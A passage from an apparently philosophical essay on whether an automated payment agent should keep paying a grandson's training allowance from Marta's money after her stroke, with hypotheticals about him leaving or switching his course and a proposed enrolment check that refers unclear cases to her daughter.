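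Respect for Marta's choice also favours paying the grandson, since she made it with capacity, about her own money, and nothing she wants after the stroke conflicts with it. Her daughter has the reason Dorsey describes in the case of the friend with a present for her mother. But if Marta needs the £7,200 for her own care in Years 4 to 6, her care should come first, as she would almost certainly have wanted. After her death, whoever has authority over the estate would have to find a lawful way to continue the payments. If there isn't one, the grandson should at least have time to make other arrangements before the money stops.

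Now suppose he leaves the course halfway through Year 5 and takes a job. If nobody tells the agent, it will pay him another £3,600 before Marta dies and continue after that. Her promise covered his training, so it no longer requires the payments. Respect for her choice now favours stopping them, because she chose to pay for a course he has given up. People who leave such instructions also have an interest in agents that follow an instruction's purpose as well as its wording.

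He may still need the money, perhaps more than before. That is a reason for his relatives to help him, and anyone who properly manages Marta's property could consider whether she would have wanted to help him too. It isn't a reason for the agent to keep paying him as if nothing had changed. The case is harder to decide if he switches from training as an electrician to training as a nurse. The payments should probably continue then, because the new course is near enough to Marta's purpose, much as a court using cy-près would look for the nearest alternative.

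The grandson is unlikely to tell the agent about any of this, because he would lose £200 a month. His college could confirm each term that he is still enrolled, and if no confirmation came, the agent could ask Marta's daughter before paying again. She might learn that he had left because he was ill and hoped to return in September. The agent could make the transfers in the meantime, but the daughter should decide whether a few months of illness still count as training.
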